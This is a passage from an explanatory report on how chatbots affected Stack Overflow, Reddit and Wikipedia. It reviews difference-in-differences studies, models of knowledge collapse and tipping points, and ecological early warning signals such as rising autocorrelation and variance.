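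The delay is shorter where people become established quickly and leave quickly. On the Data Science site, the connected core of users who answer one another shrank from 70 people in 2019 to four in 2024, according to SmarterArticles, although some of that loss may predate ChatGPT. Conditions on the invented site are also better than on Stack Overflow, since it keeps attracting 10,000 newcomers a year and its experts never start leaving faster. On Stack Overflow, counting members with more than 10,000 reputation points would hide the loss for even longer, because people keep their points when they stop contributing.

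## Wikipedia and Reddit, where the decline was smaller or absent

People on Reddit kept asking one another for advice after ChatGPT's release. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tracks 26 communities where strangers answer factual questions about subjects such as law, tax, medicine and computing. A chatbot can answer many of these questions directly. The paper compares these communities with 90 hobby communities of similar size, such as those for knitting and houseplants, where members mostly share photographs and projects.

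Their model is a difference-in-differences similar to the one del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used for Stack Overflow, but it compares communities instead of sites. It compares December 2021 through May 2022 with the same months a year later to cancel out seasonal swings. Monthly posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%. The rise could be due to chance, but the interval excludes falls larger than 3.4%, including any close to Stack Overflow's.

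Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the analysis at 66 earlier dates, to see what it reports when there is no ChatGPT to have an effect. They did the same for two other kinds of community:

| Communities | Change at ChatGPT's release | Average change at 66 earlier dates |
|---|---|---|
| Factual advice (26) | +5.1% | −0.4% |
| Emotional support (29) | −1.8% | +11.0% |
| Curiosity (6) | −18.3% | −17.9% |

The curiosity communities, where people ask questions for the fun of the answer, fell by 18.3%. They had already been declining by about 18% a year, relative to the hobby groups, for at least five years, so this fall is not strong evidence that chatbots were responsible.

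The advice communities had no such trend on average, but estimates for single dates before ChatGPT ranged from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 10%, so the 3.4% limit is probably too precise. Treating the spread of those 66 estimates as the margin of error would put the limit at about 7%. Ibrahim and Zaki use the spread only as a description, because the estimates cover overlapping periods.

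The average also covers large differences between communities. When the researchers left out one advice community at a time, the estimate rose as high as 7.4%. For one community in 26 to make that much difference, it must have lost more than a third of its posts relative to the hobby groups. By the same arithmetic, another community's posts grew by about half. Posting varies a good deal for other reasons, so ChatGPT may not have caused either change.

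Six months may have been too short for people to change their habits, but a second comparison, of 2021–22 with 2024–25, found 24% more posts in the advice communities relative to the hobby ones. This is poor evidence that chatbots help Reddit. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and began showing AI-written summaries in its search results that May, and both changes may have sent people to Reddit. Still, a rise of that size is hard to reconcile with a large delayed decline.

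### Why other studies of Reddit disagree

Gao and Hahn studied 17 advice communities on Reddit and found a decline of 0.227 posts per 10,000 members per day, which Ibrahim and Zaki convert to 8.3%. Gao and Hahn compared each community with itself a year earlier. Burtch and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and found no decline in Reddit's programming communities. Neither study used other Reddit communities in the same months as a control, so a change in growth unrelated to ChatGPT could have produced the decline in the advice communities or hidden a real one in the programming communities.

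The newer study doesn't settle what happened to programmers either, because only three of its 26 advice communities are about programming. If all three had lost 25% of their posts, the group's average would have fallen by only about 3%, a drop that variation in the other 23 could easily hide. The result from Burtch and colleagues therefore remains the better evidence on programming, though the newer study is better evidence on advice in general.

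### Social ties and machine-written posts

Burtch and colleagues suggest that social ties protected Reddit. In their view, a chatbot can supply the information people seek on Stack Overflow, but not the recognition and shared experience that partly draw them to Reddit. If so, emotional support communities should have held up better than those offering factual advice, but they did slightly worse and also fell short of their own earlier growth. Neither difference is reliable, because the two kinds of community were already diverging before ChatGPT, at a rate that varied widely. Ibrahim and Zaki draw no conclusion from the comparison.

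Questions in Reddit's advice communities did not decline, which is a problem for the theory that social ties protected Reddit, because someone who asks strangers about a tax form mostly wants information. Ibrahim and Zaki point to another difference between the sites. Stack Overflow has stricter posting rules, which may lead people to take a borderline question to a chatbot instead. This explanation fits the evidence at least as well as social ties do, though nobody has tested it directly.

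A rival explanation is that people did leave Reddit and machine-written posts took their place. Suppose that 5.1% of the posts in advice communities were extra machine-written ones. The bottom of the interval, a fall of 3.4% in all posts, would then mean a fall in human posts of

1 − 0.966 × 0.949 = 8.3%,

which is the decline that Gao and Hahn reported. Ibrahim and Zaki tested for this with software that scores how machine-like a text is. They compared average scores for 274,411 posts without labelling any single post as human or AI, so any constant bias in the software cancels out. To convert scores into shares, they had four AI models write posts to match real Reddit titles and measured how much higher these scored.

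The share of machine-written posts rose by 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, depending on which AI model set the scale. All four estimates are below 5.1 points, but three of their intervals extend above it, so replacement on that scale is unlikely but can't be excluded. The test also can't detect machine-written posts that increased equally in both kinds of community. The researchers found no extra machine writing in 223,775 comments, but their software could barely recognise replies from two of the four models.

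None of this shows whether the same people are still answering. Ibrahim and Zaki collected no account histories, to protect members of grief and crisis communities, and they counted posts but not comments. An advice community could receive as many questions as before and still have lost its best answerers.

### Readers of Wikipedia

Wikipedia can lose readers without losing editors, and it can lose the people who settle disputes and write policy while others keep editing articles. The clearest recent decline is in readers. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Wikipedia seemed unaffected by chatbots in 2023, but two years later the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs it, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year.

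Briefly's *Wikipedia Reports Traffic Decline as A.I. Changes How Users Seek Information* describes an apparent surge of human visitors in spring 2025 that turned out to be bots built to evade detection. The decline appeared only after the Foundation had improved its bot detection, so the Foundation could easily have missed it. The Foundation attributes the loss to generative AI and social media, but a year-on-year comparison can't separate their effects.

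Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, isolate one cause. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. American users began to see them by default in May 2024, but users in the European Union did not until early 2025. The two University of Washington researchers therefore compared search visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. Their averages for 499,927 English and German pairs give the result directly:

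| Edition | Monthly search visits per article, December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English Wikipedia articles kept 84.3% of their search visits and German ones kept 89.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 94.5%, a loss of 5.45% relative to German. The same comparison with French gives a relative loss of 4.82%. The estimated loss is about 100 million visits a month.

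This is an average over everyone who reads English Wikipedia, including people who never saw an Overview. If only American readers had been exposed, their search visits would have fallen by 12% to 14%. The true figure is probably lower, because Google extended the feature to other countries later in 2024.

The estimate assumes that the seasons affect all three languages alike. The period before the change runs from winter into spring, and the period after it includes the summer. American schools and universities start their summer holidays earlier than German ones, so part of the gap could be due to students being away, and a gap of five per cent is small enough for this to matter.

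According to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. Google generally says that Overviews lead people to search more and send websites higher-quality visitors. Engadget contrasts this with a Pew Research Center report that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. This difference may overstate the effect of the summaries, because the searches that produce them may need fewer clicks anyway.

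Google's objection has some force for a shop, which may prefer ten buyers to a hundred visitors who buy nothing, but less for Wikipedia, where any reader who notices a mistake can correct it. Someone who reads the same fact in an AI Overview has to go to Wikipedia before they can edit it, so referrals are a sensible measure for a community that depends on readers becoming contributors.

### Editors and coordination

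According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's summary, Lyu and colleagues found that readership fell more for recent, popular Wikipedia articles that resemble ChatGPT's output than for articles that don't. The evidence that editing also fell was weaker.

English Wikipedia had lost most of its editors before ChatGPT existed. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) analysed its edit history from January 2001 to July 2025. Editing peaked around 2007. By July 2025, the number of people editing articles each month was 69% below its peak, while the number of article edits was down 55%. The remaining editors therefore make more edits each on average, and the most active 1% make a growing share of article edits.

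Wikipedia editors do much of their work outside the articles, writing policies and guidelines on project pages and debating them on the attached talk pages. After ChatGPT's release, edits to project pages fell by 22% and edits to their talk pages fell by 25%, both relative to article edits. The number of people editing these pages fell by 13% and 21%, respectively, on the same relative measure. Reeves and colleagues found no lasting change in the trend and interpret the result as a short-lived shock.

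The relative drop in edits to Wikipedia's project pages may have been gradual rather than sudden. These edits had been falling relative to article edits for years, but the study's model uses one time trend for every type of page. Edits to project pages are down 68% from their peak and edits to articles are down 55% from theirs, a relative loss of about 28% for project pages. Without separate trends, a gradual loss like this can look like a sudden drop in December 2022, much as a simple comparison would have made ChatGPT look responsible for the decline of Reddit's curiosity communities. The study also can't show whether ChatGPT affected article edits, because it uses them as the baseline.

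The long decline in coordination is better established and probably matters more. Policy discussions drew about 7% of active editors each month at their peak, but only 0.8% by June 2025. English Wikipedia's editors could still make a difficult decision together in March 2026, when they voted to block text generated by language models after long and sometimes heated debate. But fewer people now take part in such decisions, so losing a few would do more damage than before.

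### The usual life of a wiki

English Wikipedia's editor numbers fell after 2007 and then levelled off. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes similar rises and declines in other language editions and in the 740 largest wikis on Fandom, which hosts sites about games, television series and other subjects. Editions in languages with very different numbers of speakers all seem to peak within a few years, so it is hard to argue that English Wikipedia declined merely because it ran out of potential editors.

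The Fandom figures cover only each wiki's first five years, so they can't show whether a wiki later levelled off, as English Wikipedia did, or lost all its contributors. They are also averages of wikis chosen for their size. A wiki has to grow to get into such a sample, which makes some later decline likely whatever the cause.

University of Washington's *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites* puts the start of the decline later, at five to seven years, and describes the same steep rise and gradual fall on sites about rock climbing and open-source software. One explanation is that growing sites discourage newcomers. Community Data Science Collective's *Wikia rises and declines* summarises research by Halfaker and colleagues, who found that Wikipedia responded to a flood of new contributors with formal rules, automated tools and more frequent rejection of edits, all of which were associated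 with newcomers leaving. Experienced editors had good reasons for each measure, because they had to deal with vandalism and errors, but together the measures made it harder to replace editors who left. Stack Overflow's members had a similar complaint about its moderators.

Stack Overflow also followed the usual timetable at first. Its busiest month came about six years after it opened, and activity later declined gradually, as it did on wikis that shrank and survived. A warning triggered by the first fall in contributions would have flagged English Wikipedia in 2007, yet people are still writing it nearly two decades later. Unlike those wikis, Stack Overflow has lost nearly all of its new questions since 2022.

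### WikiVault on Korean Wikipedia

One way to cope with a shortage of editors is to help each one do more. An editor interviewed in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) said that Korean Wikipedia has about 10% as many articles as the English edition but only about 2.5% as many active contributors. Translating from English was an important way to add articles, but it was very time-consuming, so one of the site's editors developed WikiVault, a translation tool built on a language model, with funding and support from Wikimedia Korea.

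WikiVault became available on 1 May 2025. A user picks an English article, and the tool finds the Korean counterparts of its links and templates, translates the text and repairs the formatting. The user is responsible for checking the draft before publishing it. Editors have to switch the tool on in their settings, a step meant to stop people from flooding the site, and every edit made with it carries a visible tag.

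Only 55 editors used WikiVault in its first ten months, but they used it to create 11.1% of all new articles and add 27% of all new text, in 0.63% of the edits. The average WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes, nearly 60 times as much as the average edit without it.

The capacity to check articles did not grow to match. Some users carefully compared each draft with the original, while one said they usually published immediately and planned to review the translation later. Another counted 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations. Editors set up a separate list for WikiVault articles and a team to work through it, but the backlog persisted. One editor feared the frustration would lead to a complete ban on AI and proposed limiting its use instead. On 23 February 2026, after a public discussion, the community introduced a daily limit per user.

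Later edits also suggest that checking was limited. In the week of their creation, articles made with WikiVault were 13.6 percentage points more likely to have text removed than comparable new articles, so they did get some cleanup. Over the next twelve weeks, people edited them about as often as the others even though they were about 65% longer, so each paragraph probably got less attention. Song and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the translations may simply have needed less correction. Some editors couldn't obtain many of the original sources in Korea, so they relied on English Wikipedia to have chosen sound ones. A translator who trusts an English article will copy any errors in it into Korean.

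WikiVault made Korean Wikipedia look healthier by article count or volume of text, but it brought in few new people. Nearly 80% of its users had made more than 1,000 edits before they tried it. Song and colleagues see a possible paradox in this, because the tool depends on judgement that editors acquired through the kind of work it may displace. One newcomer, however, said that he might have dropped out while learning the site's technical conventions if WikiVault had not handled them for him. Ten months of data can't show whether people who start this way will become capable reviewers.

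## How a community can tip into a decline it cannot reverse

English Wikipedia lost a large share of its editors after 2007 and then levelled off, whereas Stack Overflow has kept shrinking. The difference may be due to feedback, meaning the effect of one member's departure on the next member's decision to stay.

### Loops that speed up a decline and loops that slow it

Slow replies are the most obvious danger for a question-and-answer site. When answerers leave, questions wait longer and more go unanswered. People who expect to wait take their next question elsewhere. Since some askers later become answerers, the site also loses some of its future answerers, and replies get even slower.

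Other losses can lead to further losses in the same way. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that experienced members may write less as their audience shrinks. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024) models users choosing between a chatbot and a forum whose revenue rises with its share of users. A forum that loses users would then have less to spend on winning them back.

Some effects of a decline work against it. The remaining answerers have fewer rivals for each asker's attention, and on Stack Overflow, askers accepted a slightly larger share of the answers that experienced users gave after ChatGPT's release. The remaining questions are also harder on average, which may appeal to experts who had tired of repetitive ones. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that people may redirect the effort AI saves them to harder problems. If they did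 so in public, the shared stock of knowledge could grow. Users may also return to a forum when a chatbot's training data are out of date, for example after the release of a new Python package.

On Stack Overflow these stabilising effects have been too weak to stop the fall, even in the number of hard questions. This doesn't prove that the reinforcing loops caused the fall, because members might have switched to chatbots regardless of who else left. Kallel and El Louadi note that each existing study observes only one link in the loop.

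### Two stable levels and a threshold

Suppose 1,000 members of a site answer questions each month, and enough newcomers start answering to replace those who stop. This is a steady state, a level of activity that sustains itself from month to month. It is also stable, because if a bad month leaves only 700 answerers, questions still get prompt replies, newcomers keep coming, and the number climbs back.

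At 300 answerers, replies are so slow that newcomers only just replace the people who leave. This is also a steady state, but an unstable one. With 310 answerers the site grows back towards 1,000, and with 290 it shrinks to the 20 enthusiasts who would answer questions in any circumstances. The site therefore has two stable levels, 1,000 and 20, with a threshold at 300.

A sudden shock, such as a strike, can push the site below the threshold of 300 answerers. Better chatbots can also tip it by lowering the healthy level, say to 800, and raising the threshold, say to 500, until the two meet and only the low level remains. As they approach each other, the site recovers more slowly from small setbacks, and early warning signals are meant to detect this slowdown. If the chatbots then disappeared, the threshold would return to 300, but a site with 20 answerers would still be below it. This failure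 to recover after the cause is removed is called hysteresis.

Reinforcing feedback alone is not enough to produce a threshold like this. Walk, Helic and colleagues (2015), in *Activity Dynamics in Collaboration Networks*, model members of wikis and question-and-answer sites who gradually lose interest but become more active when their contacts are active. Let *r* be how fast members lose interest, relative to how strongly one contact can revive it. If everyone has *k* contacts and is equally active, their steady activity works out as

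√((*k*/*r*)² − 1).

With ten contacts, the site dies gradually as *r* rises. Activity is 1.73 when *r* is 5, 0.48 when *r* is 9, and zero when *r* is 10. If *r* falls again, a small nudge is enough to restart activity, which then recovers along the same path. In this model, contacts have the greatest effect per unit of activity when activity is low, so the first few active members do the most good. A tipping point needs something closer to the opposite, where a handful of members achieve little but a hundred can keep one another going.

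### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) derives a threshold from how much people choose to learn. In its model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People study to get their own case right, but in doing so they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. When an AI system advises on the particular case, people have less reason to study, so they add less to this shared knowledge.

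The model has three main quantities:

- *X* is the stock of general knowledge. It measures how precisely the community can estimate something that keeps changing, and equals 1 divided by the variance of that estimate.
- *e* is the effort that each person puts into learning.
- τ is AI accuracy, the precision of the AI system's advice on the particular case.

The law of motion gives the next period's stock:

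*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (*X*ₜ + λ*Ie*ₜ)).

*X*ₜ is the stock of knowledge that people inherit, and λ*Ie*ₜ is what they add to it. *I* is the number of people who share their knowledge, and λ is how much each unit of effort *e*ₜ contributes. Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods. This change makes old knowledge go stale, as answers about an obsolete version of a program do, so *X* can never exceed 1/Σ² however hard people work.

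AI accuracy affects the stock only through effort. People raise their effort until a little more would cost as much as it gained. If neither kind of knowledge is of any use without the other, this happens when

*e*^(α − 1) = *k* × *G*(*X*) × *g*(*b* + *ke* + τ).

The left side is the marginal cost of effort, since the total cost is *e*^α/α. On the right, *G*(*X*) is the probability that the community's general estimate is close enough to be useful. The bracket adds up the person's knowledge of the particular case: what they already knew (*b*), what they learn through their own effort (*ke*) and what they learn from the AI system (τ). The function *g*, the slope of *G*, gives the value of slightly more knowledge and falls as the total rises. Extra effort is therefore more worthwhile when the community knows more, and less worthwhile when the AI system is more accurate.

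Acemoglu and colleagues show that the collapsed state, *X* = 0, is stable when the exponent α is below 1.25 and unstable when it is above 1.25. When the stock *X* is already small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If α is 1.5, people only halve their effort, so the stock recovers. If α is 1.1, they cut their effort to 1/32 of its previous level, so the stock shrinks further.

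An exponent below 1.25 means people respond very strongly to incentives. If the return to effort halved, they would cut their effort to a sixteenth or less. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured this response, although the whole result depends on it. They expect it to be weak among doctors and engineers, whose licences and reputations oblige them to keep learning. It may be stronger among volunteers, who can stop at any time.

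Above 1.25, better AI still lowers the stock of knowledge but cannot create a trap. Below 1.25, there can be a high steady state as well as the collapsed one, with an unstable threshold between them. Rising AI accuracy lowers the high state and raises the threshold, so more starting points lead to collapse. At a critical accuracy, the high state and the threshold meet and disappear, and every community then collapses, however much it knew at the start.

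### The same community with a weaker and a stronger AI

With invented values (α = 1.1, *k* = 2, *b* = 0.5, Σ² = 0.2 and λ*I* = 100), iterating the equations without AI gives a threshold of 0.59 and a high steady state of 2.82. An AI system with an accuracy of 0.05 raises the threshold to 0.93 and lowers the high state to 2.29. The threshold and the high state meet at an accuracy just under 0.08, so a system with an accuracy of 0.2 leaves only the collapsed state.

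| Period | Weaker AI, starting above the threshold | Weaker AI, starting below it | Stronger AI, starting at the old high state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.54 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.51 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.93 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.02 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

The first step in the last column illustrates the calculation. With the weaker AI system, people had been adding 1.93 to the stock each period, exactly enough to keep it at 2.29. With the stronger one they add only 0.42, bringing the stock to 2.71. Allowing for change in the world, the next stock is 1/(0.2 + 1/2.71) = 1.76.

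This column also shows hysteresis, meaning that reversing the collapse can take a bigger change than the one that caused it. If the weaker AI system came back after four periods, the stock would be 1.00, just above the threshold of 0.93, and would recover. If it came back after five periods, the stock would be 0.86 and would keep falling. The community could still recover at that point if all AI disappeared, because the threshold would drop to 0.59.

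For this reason, Acemoglu and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. A regulator would first suppress all AI advice until the stock was safely above the threshold, then allow advice up to a fixed level of accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi doubt this is feasible, because developers have no incentive to make their products worse and an international limit on accuracy would be hard to define or verify.

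Community size matters as well. In the invented example, halving *I* removes the high steady state even with the weaker AI system. *I* is fixed in the model, but on a real site it falls whenever members leave, which adds a reinforcing loop that the model omits.

### Two other models of collapse

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to solve unfamiliar problems instead of a stock of knowledge. This ability, *z*, runs from 0 to 1. People build it by exploring problems for themselves, and it decays when they don't. Its rate of change is

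η*sz*^γ(1 − *z*) − ρ(1 − *s*)*z*,

where *s* is the amount of exploration, η is how fast exploration builds ability and ρ is how fast ability decays without it. AI that supplies finished answers lowers *s*. AI that prompts people to compare hypotheses can raise it.

The unstable threshold in this model is a "minimum viable capability", below which ability decays even if people explore as much as before. In Battu's illustration, where γ is 2, the threshold is about 0.05 without AI and 0.29 when people use AI at half the maximum intensity. At 58% of the maximum, the threshold meets the high steady state. Someone who then gave up AI completely could recover from any level above 0.05, so the loss becomes permanent only after nearly all the ability has gone. Someone who cut back to half the maximum intensity could recover only from above 0.29.

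The threshold exists because γ is greater than 1, which means that ability is easier to build where some already exists. Battu justifies this by arguing that mentors and established routines make an hour of practice more productive. The argument suits an expert community well, but the illustration is not calibrated to data, and if γ were below 1, ability would recover smoothly.

*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) tracks five variables: the size of an archive, its quality, the skill of an AI model, human skill and the number of questions people ask the model. A good archive improves the skill of both people and the model, and both add to the archive. If machine-written material dominates and people learn mainly from AI, declines in quality and skill reinforce each other. Less skilled people also ask the model more questions, which adds still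 more machine-written material to the archive.

This model has more of the relevant loops than the other two, but its simulations don't demonstrate hysteresis. All nine start from the same values and differ only in their parameters, so they show that different conditions lead to different outcomes. To find two stable states, the researchers would have to run the same parameters from different starting points.

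They also report that stricter checks on machine-written material prevent the collapse. However, the simulation that avoids collapse also has five times as much human contribution per unit of skill as the one that collapses, and 40% less AI contribution per question. The stricter checks may have helped, but this comparison can't establish that they were enough.

Nettasinghe and Zhao also fit the equation for archive size to Wikipedia, using 33 months of data on either side of ChatGPT's release. The human coefficient, measured in new pages per active editor, falls from 0.70 to 0.22. The AI coefficient, measured in new pages per million page views before adjusting for material that editors reject, rises from almost zero to 0.96. Because the units differ, comparing the two coefficients doesn't show that machines have taken over.

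Page views are also a poor proxy for questions put to AI, because a reader who asks a chatbot instead of opening an article lowers page views while raising the number of AI questions. Nettasinghe and Zhao describe the fit as a proof of concept, not a causal test. The fit is not evidence that Wikipedia is near a tipping point.

### What the models leave out

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people are identical and live for one period. They have no reputation to protect and no skill left over from earlier years, so they can all cut their effort at once. Members of a real community differ, and some would carry on when others stopped. Their skills also last, which would slow a collapse and make it harder to notice.

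Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that the most important omission is an older generation that teaches. Robbins draws on anthropological research that attributes human longevity partly to women past childbearing age who devote themselves to the next generation. Senior practitioners can do the same by passing on knowledge. They don't study to solve a problem of their own, so they have no reason to stop when an AI system can solve such problems. Robbins concludes that even a few such people would keep adding some knowledge after everyone else had given up, so *X* = 0 would no longer be a steady state.

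This is mathematically correct. In the invented example, suppose that teachers add 0.05 to the stock every period, less than 3% of what the healthy community adds with the weaker AI system. The trap then disappears, and the stock climbs to about 2.3 from any starting point. The stronger AI system would still reduce the stock to about 0.5, but it would recover once the weaker system returned. If teachers add only 0.02, a trap remains. The stock can get stuck at 0.33 and has to exceed 0.85 to escape.

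Robbins's proposal has a long-term weakness, because a site that keeps too few newcomers will eventually run short of teachers. Teachers can also leave for reasons unrelated to their own learning, as Stack Overflow's moderators did when they went on strike.

The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is false in some fields. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists, and argue that AI can also help people turn private solutions into public documentation. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this in an extension on synthetic data, which AI systems generate without human effort. They add a fixed amount of machine-made knowledge to the stock each period, which has the same mathematical effect as Robbins's teachers. The worst outcome is then a low level of knowledge instead of none.

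In the extension, more accurate AI advice still reduces human effort and lowers the stock, as long as the amount of synthetic data stays the same. But if AI systems get better at both giving advice and discovering things, the overall effect could be positive or negative. They are most likely to contribute real knowledge where a machine can check the result, as in mathematical proof. Much of programming comes close to this because a developer can run the code, although running it won't show which design will be easiest to maintain in ten years.

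*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) drops another assumption, that the AI system's advice stays equally accurate while the community's knowledge collapses. In Le's model, people can either ask an AI model or find out for themselves at a cost, and the AI model learns from what they write. If too few people find out for themselves, the AI model's answers become outdated, and finding out becomes worthwhile again. For example, if a correct answer is worth 1 and finding out costs 0.2, people will go back to finding out for themselves whenever the AI model is right less than 80% of the time.

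The two models differ on how a shortage of knowledge affects incentives. In Le's model, a shortage raises the reward for finding things out, which stabilises the system, while in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues it lowers the reward because people can no longer use what they learn. Both effects seem real. An experienced programmer who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot will investigate, whereas a beginner may not understand enough to start. A community that still has experts is therefore more likely to correct itself than one that has already lost them. Le's experiments with language models confirm that copied facts go out of date as the world changes, but the part of Le's model about people's choices is theoretical.

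### What irreversible means when the archive survives

If everyone stopped posting on Stack Overflow tomorrow, its archive would remain, and anyone with a copy could use it to start another site. But the community would no longer correct the archive or extend it to new problems. A decline is irreversible, as the term is used here, if restoring the earlier conditions would not bring back that activity within a stated time unless somebody also paid to rebuild the community. The time has to be long enough for newcomers to become experts, or every slow recovery would count as irreversible. The definition sets aside paid rebuilding because an owner with enough money could pay specialists to answer questions until volunteers returned.

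A 99% fall is not enough to show that a site has passed a tipping point. A site with only one steady state would shrink just as much if improving chatbots kept lowering that state. Chatbots are unlikely to get worse, so a site would stay small whether or not it had passed a tipping point, and the question counts might look the same in both cases.

How to rescue the site depends on whether it has one stable level or two. If it has two and has fallen to the lower one, temporarily paying for answers could lift it over the threshold, after which it would sustain itself. If only a low level exists, the site will sink back when the money runs out, and only a lasting change will help, such as permanent funding or a new purpose.

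The models don't show whether Stack Overflow has a threshold, because the same equations produce one with some parameter values and not with others, and nobody has measured the values for a real community. Battu suggests a more direct test, in which similar groups end up with the same level of AI assistance but some first go through a period of heavier use. If all the groups then cope equally well with unfamiliar problems, the heavier use has had no lasting effect and there is no sign of hysteresis. If the heavier users do worse, they may just need more time, so the researchers would have to keep testing them long enough to see whether they catch up.

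## How ecological early warning signals work

Ecologists seldom know enough about a lake or a fishery to calculate its tipping point, so they look for early warning signals, statistical changes such as rising variance that should appear before the system reaches that point. Most of these signals arise because a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears a tipping point. A record of the system's ordinary fluctuations may reveal this slowing even if its equations are unknown.

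### A fish stock near its threshold

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, demonstrate the methods on a simulated resource under growing harvest, which can stand for the fish in a lake. If *x* is the stock and *c* is the harvest rate, then with their parameter values the stock changes at the rate

*x*(1 − *x*/10) − *cx*²/(*x*² + 1).

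The first term is natural growth, which stops when the stock reaches 10, the most the lake can support. The second term is the catch. The stock is steady when the two are equal, and the slope of the formula at that point determines how fast the stock returns after a small disturbance:

| Harvest rate | Healthy stock | Share of a small deviation left after one step | Steps for a deviation to shrink to 37% |
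|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 46% | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 62% | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 83% | 5.2 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 96% | 26 |

At a harvest rate of about 2.604, the healthy state disappears and the stock collapses to about 0.4. It recovers only if the rate then falls below about 1.79. Stock size is a poor warning sign, because just before the collapse the stock is still more than half as large as under light fishing. By then, however, recovery from a disturbance takes 20 times as long. Most of this slowing occurs near the threshold. At a rate of 2.5, more than 90% of the way from 1.0 to the threshold, a deviation still shrinks to 37% of its initial size in about five steps.

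As the harvest rate rises, recovery slows because the healthy state and the unstable threshold below it move closer together. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. Between the two states, growth slightly exceeds the catch, and this surplus pushes a depleted stock back up. The surplus shrinks as the gap narrows. When the two states meet, the slope of net growth against stock size is zero and nothing pulls the stock back.

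### What slow recovery does to the data

Let *d*ₜ be the deviation from the steady state at step *t*. As long as deviations are small, each one is a fixed fraction *r* of the last plus a new random shock, such as a good spawning season:

*d*ₜ₊₁ = *r* × *d*ₜ + shock.

In the fishery, *r* rises from 0.46 under light fishing towards 1 at the threshold. Researchers cannot observe *r* directly, but they can use a series of measurements to calculate two quantities that it determines.

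One early warning signal is lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the value just before it. We can find it by multiplying both sides of the equation by *d*ₜ and averaging over many steps. The new shock is unrelated to the current deviation, so the shock term averages to zero. This leaves *r* times the variance, since the variance is the average of *d*ₜ². Dividing by the variance gives the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is therefore *r*.

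The other is the variance itself. Squaring both sides of the equation and averaging gives *V* = *r*²*V* + *s*², where *V* is the variance of the deviations and *s*² is the variance of the shocks. Therefore

*V* = *s*²/(1 − *r*²).

The time a deviation takes to shrink to 37% is −1/ln *r* steps. All three quantities rise together:

| *r* (lag-1 autocorrelation) | Variance, as a multiple of *s*² | Recovery time in steps |
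|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99.5 |

Variance rises near the threshold because the effects of old shocks have not faded when new ones arrive. In the formula, variance becomes infinite at the threshold, but a real system would tip before that, since the equation holds only for small deviations.

Variance is the more ambiguous of the two indicators, because it also rises when the shocks get bigger. If shocks double in size while *r* stays at 0.5, the variance is 5.33 times the original *s*², almost the same as if *r* had risen to 0.9 with no change in the shocks. Autocorrelation doesn't depend on the size of the shocks. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, Brock and Carpenter (2012) address this ambiguity by estimating the system's pull and its random shocks separately, but their indicators become very uncertain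 near the threshold, where they matter most.

Agreement between recovery rates estimated from autocorrelation and from variance is less reassuring than some researchers assume, as Liu, Morr and colleagues (2025) show in *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators*. The variance method needs a value for *s*², which researchers estimate from the same series using the same autocorrelation. In a long series without gaps, the two estimates therefore agree almost automatically. Any difference between them depends mainly on how far the first data point is from the average, which is not a measure of the system's stability.

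### The detection procedure

Dakos and colleagues raised the harvest rate steadily from 1 to about 2.68 over 1,000 steps, with random shocks and some measurement error. The stock collapsed at around step 970, shortly after the rate passed the threshold. They analysed only the data from before the collapse, in the following order.

The researchers first removed the trend by drawing a smooth curve through the data and keeping only the differences from it. They did this because a series that is merely declining also has high autocorrelation, since neighbouring values are both high early on and both low later. If a series falls steadily by four times the standard deviation of its noise, its lag-1 autocorrelation will be about 0.57 even if the noise has no memory. Seasons have a similar effect, because one quiet week in December tends to follow another, so a seasonal series also needs a correction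 for the time of year.

Next they chose a moving window half as long as the series, or 485 points, and calculated the autocorrelation and standard deviation of the data inside it. They then moved the window forward one step at a time, repeating the calculation until they reached the end of the series. This produced a new series for each indicator, showing how it changed over time.

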